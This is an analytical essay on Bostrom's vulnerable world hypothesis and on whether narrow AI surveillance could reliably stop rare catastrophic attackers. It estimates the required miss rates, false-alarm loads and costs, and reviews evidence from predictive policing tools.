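# Can narrow AI surveillance prevent catastrophic attacks in a vulnerable world?

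## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the proposal to monitor everyone

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it polices individuals and how it settles conflicts between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, named and precisely defined it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His most controversial suggestion is that a country's only general defence against some inventions would be to watch everyone all the time and stop the few who begin preparing an attack.

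Software would have to do most of the monitoring, which raises the question of whether AI built for single, bounded tasks would be capable enough. A state with only such tools, and nothing more advanced, might also be able to make itself impossible to remove.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents ...". Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful.

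Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history called "easy nukes". On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

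In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard cannot keep the secret, because to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he has to tell them why. Even if he won over Einstein, and the two of them persuaded President Roosevelt to shut every university physics department, the displaced physicists would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. The government could try to eliminate the ingredients instead, but civilization depends on metal, old glass would lie around for years after glassmaking stopped, and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious to destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live with paid informants, police raids on their homes and continuous digital monitoring. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society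 is too broken for anyone to assemble a bomb.

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, objected to the example when he interviewed Bostrom on stage in April 2019, in *How civilization could destroy itself*. He suggested that if nuclear explosions were that easy, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom replied, according to Amara's transcript, that some things that are easy to do on purpose, such as stacking ten blocks, never happen by chance in nature. His reply shows that a stable planet does not rule out black balls, though it gives no reason to think that the urn holds one.

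Bostrom concedes that the metaphor has limits. In it, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, but researchers often have clues about where a line of work leads, and some inventions cannot arrive before others. It also leaves out protective inventions, though on stage he added that there might be "golden balls" that would help protect against the black ones, and that he did not know in which order they would come out.

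### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is more than a billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined death toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and had mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom also describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction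 or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but he uses the lower threshold because he wants to know when a catastrophe becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people who are deeply suspicious of state surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

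- States have only a limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for detecting and stopping a destructive act before someone carries it out. No state can make it virtually impossible for a person or small group on its territory to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has only a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
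- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the apocalyptic residual.

Anarchy in this sense is a matter of degree, and it exists within countries as well as between them. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. Societies survive these failures because one murderer can do only limited damage.

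Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if the hypothesis is true, doom is not certain, since the world could leave the default condition in time, or a protective technology could close the vulnerability.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The case for monitoring individuals rests mainly on what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make the devastation of civilization extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still meet this definition. If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would plainly be vulnerable. If a bomb of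 a few kilotons took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single point of release, the technology would qualify, because one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

In the "easy nukes" case, no single attacker can devastate civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be very hard. The danger comes from hundreds of attackers who each destroy one city, without needing to meet or coordinate. Bostrom argues that a large enough population would contain such attackers, because any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or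 curiosity, or as part of an extortion scheme.

Much of the argument depends on this step, which Bostrom supports with precedent and plausibility rather than measurement. He points to the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and to al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, in his judgement, would likely have used them. He also mentions hackers who have disabled city services for ransom, but grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. The size of the residual matters a great deal for a technology that needs hundreds of willing attackers, but hardly at all for a pathogen that needs only one.

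The other types have different causes. A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that leads well-meaning people to devastate civilization by accident, as would happen if a physics experiment set off a process that consumed the planet. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, as nuclear states would if whichever struck first could escape retaliation. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act and the combined effect is devastating, as would happen if global warming were several times worse than it is.

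Monitoring individuals does little about most of these vulnerabilities. Governments can hold polluters accountable after they emit, and can tolerate missing a few. For Type-2a vulnerabilities, Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

### Four routes to stability

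Bostrom lists four ways a vulnerable world could protect itself. It could restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

He quickly rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic. He counts ideas and institutional designs as technologies, so a halt would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. A successful halt would also mean permanent stagnation, which he regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does favour restraint in particular fields, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make weapons material cheaper to produce. More broadly, he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This policy gains time but cannot solve a case in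 which destruction stays easier than defence indefinitely.

Changing motives looks even less effective against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Some technologies would need only one willing user, so persuasion or treatment would have to eliminate the apocalyptic residual. Even for technologies that need more users, Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain. That number depends on whether a new weapon lets one person kill a million people, ten million or a billion, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely.

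An example shows how this produces his figure. Let R be the number of people in the residual who can get the technology, and let N be the number of attackers that devastation requires. Devastation follows if N is no greater than R. If the probability of N is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale starting from one, the risk is proportional to log R. Halving R lowers log R by log 2, so the risk falls by the fraction log 2 / log R. That is about 10 per cent for a residual of 1,000 people and about 5 per cent for a residual of one million. The result depends on the even spread, an assumption that reflects ignorance of N and could be wrong for any particular technology. Bostrom does see a use for screening people in the early years of a dangerous technique, when only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can perform it.

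Some narrower defences also fail as general solutions. Censorship does not stop a second scientist from making the same discovery. Restricting materials works when they are rare, but not when they are as common as glass, metal and batteries. Deterrence does not stop people who accept their own destruction, even if they are certain to be caught.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks the world would need both in some cases. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, each state would need the means to stop its own residents from releasing one, and every other state would depend on its success. Global governance would be needed to make sure that every state did its part. Bostrom compares a government that declined to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, though the danger to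 everyone else would be far greater.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after an eighteenth-century prison design in which an unseen guard could observe any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud, where AI software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements, nearby objects and other cues in real time.

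When the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast offices staffed around the clock. There a "freedom officer" reviews the video and audio. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who carries on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where there are other adequate sensors, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

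The sketch includes some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. AI tools and human supervisors watch the officers for signs of abuse. Bostrom presents all these details only as illustrations. In one variant, the software sends an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identified version if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. In a partial version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. He expects that falling prices for cameras, storage and computing may soon make even the full system affordable.

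In the vignette, the AI classifies activity, hides parts of images and helps to audit staff, while people judge whether the activity is an attack and act on that judgement. No machine has to plan an operation, question a suspect or decide whether to use force. On its face, the Panopticon therefore looks like something engineers could build from narrow tools.

The difficulty is defining "suspicious". Someone has to specify for the classifier, by rules or by examples, what preparing a catastrophe looks like, and Bostrom does not explain how. Human officers cannot catch a plot that the software classifies as ordinary behaviour, because they see only the feeds it forwards.

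### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives people a *pro tanto* reason to favour stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. He writes that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This reason supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. He says little about the difficulties and almost nothing about the possible harms, but warns readers not to conclude that he thinks the objections are weak. He does not settle whether such a system would be desirable all things considered.

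Press accounts of the TED interview were less careful. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (2019), in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, said that he had argued in favour of it, but also printed his statement that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said the paper observes that a general ability to stabilise civilization against black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways of resolving the worst coordination failures. On stage he had spoken of "huge downsides" and "massive risks".

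He said much the same in 2024 in a conversation with Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking. The Cognitive Revolution reran the conversation in its episode *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*. He said he chose the name "freedom tag" to stress the device's Orwellian character, and that his gut sympathy was with individuals who defy the state. He described himself as more agnostic about what would actually make the future go best.

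Even so, in the 2019 paper Bostrom considers building the system in advance and keeping it largely unused. He argues that a state could not build a reliable system overnight, and that there might be only days or hours of warning before a black ball comes into use, so a society that waited for proof could be too late. He accepts that building it early would risk totalitarian abuse, but says the risk might be worth taking. He also tells anyone with influence over these matters that fundamental change may be the only general protection, although he would start with partial measures, mostly in biotechnology. His argument can fairly be summarized as a conditional claim that if a Type-1 technology with everyday ingredients arrives, only something like universal monitoring can contain it. He does not say how likely such a technology is, or how much liberty it would justify giving up beforehand.

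### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and three tests

Narrow AI here means a system built for one specific task, such as matching faces or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A general-purpose model can handle many tasks that its developers did not specifically build it for. Large language models, for example, learn from enormous quantities of text and can then summarise, translate, write computer code and answer questions. The distinction depends on what a system can do, so a language model is still general-purpose when a police force uses it for only one task.

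Bostrom's vignette predates today's language models, and his later remarks lean towards general AI. He told Greenberg, according to The Cognitive Revolution, that with unlimited time people might write separate software for every intellectual task in the economy, but that one AI able to learn them all seemed a lot easier to build. He was talking about automating work, but designers of surveillance face a similar choice, since a collection of separate detectors covers only what somebody thought to build a detector for.

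In an interview with UnHerd in November 2023, Bostrom described a more integrated form of surveillance, in which facial recognition, gait recognition (identifying people by how they walk), credit card records and people's communications would all feed into "one giant model". He thought such a model would give a good idea of what each person was doing and intending, and that a regime using it might become immune to overthrow. Working out a stranger's intentions from all these sources is much less bounded than the narrow task of recognising a face or a gait, and in the 2019 vignette human officers did that part.

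Bostrom says that the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long an attacker needs to use the technology, how observable the attacker's actions are, and whether observers can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. Together with his argument about states that refuse to take part, these considerations yield three tests of whether a narrow AI surveillance system would suffice against a Type-1 vulnerability.

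The system must distinguish people preparing an attack from the far larger number doing something harmless that looks similar, even when the method is new. In the "easy nukes" world, a bomb-maker at a workbench would look much like a glazier or a hobbyist with a battery.

Surveillance must detect an attack early enough for an officer to review the alert and for someone to reach and stop the attacker. If a weapon takes five people a year to build, there is time to recheck alerts and correct mistakes, but if it takes an afternoon, there may be only an hour or two. Arresting attackers after the explosion is no use against people whom punishment does not deter.

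It must do both everywhere, including in remote districts, badly governed states and countries whose governments object on principle. The harm from a gap in coverage depends on the weapon. A bomb built in an unmonitored country may destroy a city there or in a neighbouring country. But if a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, everyone's protection depends on the least monitored place on Earth.

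## How few attackers the system may miss

How reliable the system must be depends on how many people would try to use the weapon and how many successful attacks the world could survive. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. He does not derive the figure from any count or survey. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, one in a million is 8,200 attackers.

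### When a single success is fatal

Let N be the world's population, r the share of people in the residual, and m the miss rate, meaning the share of real attack preparations that the whole system fails to stop. Assume for now that everyone in the residual can get the weapon, that each person makes one attempt, and that a failure to stop one attacker has no connection with a failure to stop another. The system then stops any given attacker with probability 1 − m, and it stops all rN of them with probability

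(1 − m)^(rN), or roughly exp(−mrN) when m is small.

The product mrN is the average number of attacks that succeed. For 8,200 attackers, the formula gives these results:

| Miss rate | Average number of successful attacks | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.82 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 in 816,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

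A police force that stopped 99 per cent of the 8,200 attackers would still let 82 succeed. If one success is enough to devastate the world, as with a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, a system that misses one attacker in 10,000 leaves devastation more likely than not. A 99 per cent chance of avoiding it requires a miss rate of about 1 in 816,000. If building the weapon took a team of five, the 8,200 could make at most 1,640 attempts, which would relax the requirement to about 1 in 163,000.

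That allowance has to cover every way the system can fail. Sensors must reach the attacker, software must flag the preparations, a reviewer must take the alarm seriously and police must arrive in time. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the system misses about 0.4 per cent of attackers, and 33 succeed. Gaps in coverage alone could use up the allowance. If the residual is spread evenly over the world, any group of 10,000 people whom the sensors do not reach has about a 1 per cent chance of including an attacker.

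The calculation also covers only one round of attempts. Bostrom points out that if no protective technology is possible, the world stays permanently vulnerable, and new people would keep joining the residual. If 8,200 people tried every year for 50 years, the system would need a miss rate of about 1 in 41 million to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt.

### When the world could survive some attacks

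The requirement is much looser for a weapon that destroys one city at a time. If losing ten cities were tolerable, the system could miss about 1 attacker in 820. At that rate the average loss would be ten cities, but the toll would exceed ten about four times in ten. For 99 per cent confidence of losing no more than ten, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 1,700.

Even that is stricter than Bostrom's definition of devastation requires, since in the "easy nukes" case devastation might take attacks on several hundred cities. If the threshold were 300 cities, a system that missed 2 per cent of attackers would lose about 164 cities and stay below it, though nobody would call that safe. For the same 8,200 attackers, the tolerable miss rate ranges from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 816,000, depending on how much damage one person can do. Bostrom thinks a government might have to build the system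 before it knows what the next black ball is. It would then have to build for the strict end of that range.

### False alarms and the people who review them

A detector could miss no attackers by flagging everyone, so the miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless people or activities that the detector flags in a given period. Suppose the software wrongly flags a harmless person once in every 10,000 days of monitoring. Measurements of real detectors would have to confirm this assumption, which is already demanding because software that judged each minute of footage separately could raise only one false alarm in 14.4 million judgements.

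Each person would set off a false alarm about once every 27 years, or 820,000 false alarms a day across 8.2 billion people. If each of the 8,200 attackers acts once during a year, only about 22 real plots begin on an average day, so reviewers would see about 36,500 false alarms for every true one.

At ten minutes per alarm, the work would take about 17,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Covering those shifts would require perhaps 24,000 officers on a five-day week, before holidays and sickness, which is manageable for the whole world. Keeping the officers attentive would be harder. Each would review 48 alarms a shift but, working 230 shifts a year, would see a real plotter only about once every three years, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would almost always be right.

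If reviewers dismiss 1 per cent of true alarms, 82 attackers get through, even if every other part of the system is perfect. If two people reviewed each alarm independently, and police followed it up whenever either was suspicious, the expected number of attackers missed would fall below one. With three reviewers it would fall to about 0.008, which meets the strict standard but would take some 51,000 shifts a day. Police would also have to follow up more false alarms, since any one of the three reviewers could trigger a visit.

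Bostrom's variant, in which 100 randomly chosen citizens view each alarm, goes much further. If each viewer recognised a real plot even half the time, the chance that fewer than ten would vote to forward it would be negligible. But 820,000 alarms a day would require 82 million viewings, so everyone on Earth, including infants, would have to view one about once every 100 days.

In the "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. For 8,200 plotters, that is 820,000 innocent prisoners, which equals one day's false alarms at the assumed rate. Over a year, the software would raise about 300 million false alarms. To keep to Bostrom's ratio, officers would have to clear all but one in 365 of the people wrongly flagged, while clearing almost no real plotters.

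He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. An alarm alone would indicate a probability far below that threshold, because only about one flagged person in 36,500 is a plotter. The visit, the questioning and any search would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

### Shared blind spots

The formula and the gains from extra reviewers both depend on misses being independent. Real misses would tend to cluster, because attackers face the same software, training manuals and police procedures. If a bomb-maker's hands move exactly as they would in repairing a lamp, a hundred reviewers will all mistake the work for a lamp repair.

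Let q be the probability that a single flaw, such as a faulty software update or a classifier that mistakes a weapon design for a hobby project, lets every attacker through. The chance that no attack succeeds cannot exceed 1 − q, however well the system performs otherwise. A 99 per cent chance of safety therefore requires q to be at most 1 per cent.

Whether clustered misses are worse than independent ones depends on the weapon, so a system's average miss rate is not enough to judge it by. Suppose two systems each miss 1 per cent of 8,200 attackers on average. In the first, the misses are independent, and about 82 attackers succeed. In the second, all the misses come from a single flaw, with a 1 per cent chance that all 8,200 attackers succeed and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The second system is far better against a pathogen that needs only one release. It may be worse against city-destroying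 bombs, because 82 lost cities are below Bostrom's threshold of several hundred, whereas 8,200 successful bombers would end civilization.

One missed attack could also make others more likely, because attackers can learn from one another. Bostrom argues that after one nuclear attack by an individual, the idea of carrying out another would be in everyone's mind. Publicity about the attack could reveal how the attacker got past the sensors, and others could copy the method until engineers closed the gap.

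Backup detectors help less than multiplying their miss rates implies if they tend to miss the same attacks. Two detectors that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were unrelated. If the second detector misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the first, perhaps because engineers trained both on the same examples, together they miss one in 10,000. Over about 8,200 attacks, this lowers the chance that none succeeds from 99 per cent to 44 per cent.

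Testing could not easily settle this either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 816,000, testers would have to stage about 2.4 million attacks and the system would have to catch every one. Even then, they would have tested only the attack methods they had thought of.

### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world population would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price per person fell to around US$140 a year. That price is illustrative, not an estimate of today's cost. It works out at about 1.6 cents for each hour of video and audio, including transmission, storage and analysis.

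For 8.2 billion people, the cost is about $1.15 trillion a year. If world output is around $120 trillion at market exchange rates, that is 0.96 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world output is closer to $210 trillion and the share is about 0.55 per cent. The claim that the cost is below 1 per cent therefore holds on both measures, though only just on the first. When Bostrom published it in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so output had to exceed $108 trillion for the claim to be true. It did at purchasing power parity but not at market exchange rates.

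Market exchange rates are probably better for pricing cameras and computer chips, which cost about the same everywhere, and purchasing power parity is probably better for local wages. A world total also doesn't show who would pay. In a country with an annual output of $1,000 per person, $140 a head would be 14 per cent of output, so richer states would have to cover much of the cost or accept gaps in coverage.

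Review would add very little to the system's cost at the false-alarm rate assumed above. Officers would spend about 50 million hours a year on alarms, which at $20 an hour costs $1 billion, or 12 cents per person monitored. If the software instead flagged each person once every ten days, review would cost about $1 trillion a year and nearly double the total cost. Designers could therefore easily afford three reviewers per alarm if their software were accurate, but hardly even one if it were poor.

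Bostrom adds that at $140 per person the system would plausibly pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons. Those savings come only if the authorities use the system against ordinary crime, so a system used only against plots of mass destruction would be a net expense in every year without an attack.

### Disputes over the size of the residual

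The arithmetic so far assumes a rate of one in a million. Some critics object that very few people want a catastrophe. They argue that people who use violence to win something may be open to negotiation, and that those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer and probably less competent. People have also had the means to do terrible harm for some time, and few have used them.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, because his residual includes extortionists and the merely curious, who need not want civilization to end. The rest does loosen the requirement, but only in proportion to the number of attackers. With a residual of one in 100 million people, there would be 82 attackers, and a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all would need a miss rate of about 1 in 8,200. With one in a billion, there would be eight, and the system could miss about 1 in 800 for the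 same chance of stopping them all.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) modelled the narrower risk that individuals or very small groups would engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He estimated that in a given year about 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make such a virus, as would about 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 per million of the others in his model. He drew on historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with other rare events. Six subject-matter experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the work and reached similar median results, with wide uncertainty.

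These rates look far smaller than one in a million because they are yearly. Over 50 adult years, 0.01 per million a year adds up to 0.5 per million, and the rate for biologists adds up to 15 per million. If the lowest rate held for the whole world population, there would be 82 attempts a year. So Righetti's figures are roughly compatible with Bostrom's over the same length of time, but they are for attempts at something very difficult, and more people might attempt something easy.

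Righetti's own scenarios include such an effect. He assumes that if future AI systems could coach amateurs through laboratory work and attack planning, attempts would double among everyone except biologists, who already have the skills. So the size of the residual depends partly on the weapon, and the figure of 8,200 could be too low for the technologies that worry Bostrom most.

Righetti also estimated that the authorities or other obstacles would today stop about 67 per cent of would-be attackers who are biologists and 33 per cent of the rest, so current defences would miss between a third and two-thirds of the people who could make the virus. The world is as safe as it is mainly because few people both want to make the virus and know how. Righetti put the chance of an epidemic from such an attack at about 0.15 per cent a year without further AI progress, with a range of 0.02 to 1.4 per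 cent.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) offers a simple model of this difficulty. It treats an attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. The attacker's chance of completing each step rises with his resources along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest attackers to near certainty for the strongest. In the model, a successful attacker would probably be well resourced, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the likelier source of a successful attack.

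Suppose a weak attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step of an attack and a strong one has a 95 per cent chance. Over ten steps, the weak attacker succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and the strong one about 600 times, so one strong attacker is as dangerous as about 600 weak ones. Over two steps, the strong attacker is only about 3.6 times as dangerous, and the number of weak attackers matters most.

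This suggests changing the formula for the average number of successes to kmrN, where k is the share of the residual that could complete all the other steps. If k is 1 in 1,000, there are effectively eight attackers instead of 8,200, and the system could miss about 1 in 800. But a Type-1 technology is easy to use, so k would be close to 1. Sandberg and Nelson's model gives good reason to doubt that such a vulnerability exists today, but much less reason to think that the system could safely miss more attackers if one appeared.

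Surveillance would be one more step in the chain, and strong attackers would probably be better at that step too. Suppose that a skilled 1 per cent of the 8,200 evade detection one time in ten, and the rest one time in 10,000. On average, about nine attackers would succeed, eight of them from the skilled 1 per cent. Testing the system on ordinary offenders would therefore greatly underestimate the miss rate.

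The microbiologist Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, goes further and argues that poorly resourced attackers cannot cause a global biological catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would require an organism that spreads widely and is new to the people defending against it. Whether a new organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, so its maker could not predict this from the design and would need large, slow and expensive tests. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and recommends that intelligence agencies look for the few large programmes capable of such work.

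If he is right, k is practically zero for lone attackers with biological weapons, and monitoring everyone would waste effort against them. But his argument is theoretical, as he acknowledges, and he derives his multipliers from general reasoning rather than measurement. It also covers only biology, so a different black ball could still be easy to use. Montague reads Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that numerous weak actors pose most of the danger, and he presents his paper as a reply to them. Their abstract limits that conclusion to short chains, so the two papers disagree less than he suggests.

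*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. Its author attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and thinks that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The author admits that these estimates rest on heuristics and are very uncertain. Past attacks cannot settle the disagreement, because there would have been few attacks whether few people were willing or many were willing but incapable.

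Other specialists think it is a mistake to focus on individuals. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who also co-wrote the risk-chain paper. They complain that AI companies and others concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. These neglected cases could be the hardest for a surveillance system. A government that ran its own weapons programme would also control the sensors in its territory and could exempt its scientists.

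Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, proposes that governments shrink the residual instead, through deradicalization. Bostrom's low estimate of the gain from halving the residual, 5 or 10 per cent, applies to a world without strong preventive policing, where so many people would attack that half as many would usually still be enough to cause a catastrophe. With a nearly perfect surveillance system, the expected number of successful attackers, mrN, is well below one. The chance of a fatal attack is then almost exactly mrN, so halving r halves the risk, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent in the strict example. With a miss rate of 1 in 100, halving the residual would still leave about 41 successful attackers. Deradicalization is therefore most valuable alongside a system that already works extremely well, unless the system's own repression creates new members of the residual.

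## What narrow detectors achieve when they monitor people

The miss rates and false-alarm rates used so far are assumptions, because nobody has measured either for plots of mass destruction. But police forces already use narrow software against ordinary crime, and evaluators have tested some of it. Some programs forecast where crimes will happen, some score people by their risk of violence, and others use face recognition to pick wanted people out of a crowd. Face recognition has by far the best results, but its task is the least like finding a secret attacker.

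### Forecasting where crime will happen

The American program Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, used a police department's records of past crimes to produce a daily list of places to patrol. Each forecast was for one type of crime during one police shift in an area about 500 feet square. The company claimed that patrolling these areas would make crimes there less likely.

If that claim is true, the forecasts are hard to check. When an officer visits a box and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or the officer may have scared the offender away. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), by journalists at The Markup, avoids this problem by studying Plainfield, New Jersey, where the police had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. It compares 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with the crimes in police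 reports, using only forecasts for boxes that no officer visited during the forecast shift. It enlarges the boxes to 600 feet square to allow for imprecise addresses.

Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6 per cent) were right. For burglary, 0.1 per cent were right. Across all the types of crime it covered, the software anticipated 34 of 336 reported crimes.

Plainfield has an area of about six square miles, so Geolitica's forecasts of robbery and assault covered roughly 2 per cent of the city's area and hours. Of those crimes, 14 per cent fell within the forecasts, about seven times as many as would have fallen within randomly placed boxes. The burglary forecasts did about twice as well as chance. The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than someone throwing darts blindly at a map is therefore a little unfair. But crime is so concentrated that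 beating chance is easy. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5 per cent of the city's blocks, so an officer who knew the worst streets might have done as well as Geolitica without any software.

The most favourable evidence comes from a field trial by Mohler et al. (2015), which compared an algorithm's forecasts with those of a dedicated crime analyst. The algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime. Patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed the analyst had no significant effect. Developers of the software co-wrote the paper. In another trial, a different team found that forecasting did not reduce property crime, but could not tell whether the idea had failed or police had applied it unevenly.

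A 7.4 per cent fall would be worthwhile for burglary. Against weapons of mass destruction, the system could miss only one attacker in 50 even under the loosest requirement calculated earlier, whereas Geolitica's forecasts missed nine reported crimes in ten. Some forecasts that The Markup counted as wrong may have matched unreported crimes, since only about 41 per cent of victims of violent crime in the United States go to the police. Counting those matches could raise the share of forecasts that were right, but not the share of reported crimes that the software predicted.

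Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, but police are still testing AI forecasting. The University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot in February 2026, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. The pilot is partly meant to find out whether such a system is fit for practical use.

### Scoring individuals

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department tried to predict who would be involved in gun violence, using a statistical model built from records of which people it had arrested together. The 426 people the model rated at highest risk were put on the Strategic Subjects List. Some of them were not under court supervision, and detectives had not necessarily identified them as active criminals. Headquarters sent the list to district commanders, who each decided what to do about the people on it.

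Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and modelled the city's homicide trend. People on the list became victims of shootings and homicides about as often as the comparison group, and the study found no effect on the city's homicide trend. The one clear difference was that police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting. They suggest that some officers used the list as a source of leads for closing shooting cases.

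The study measured the effect of the whole programme, so this result doesn't show whether the model identified the wrong people or commanders responded badly to good predictions. Chicago had given its commanders no standard response to follow. The result does show that a police force can have a risk score without knowing how to use it for prevention.

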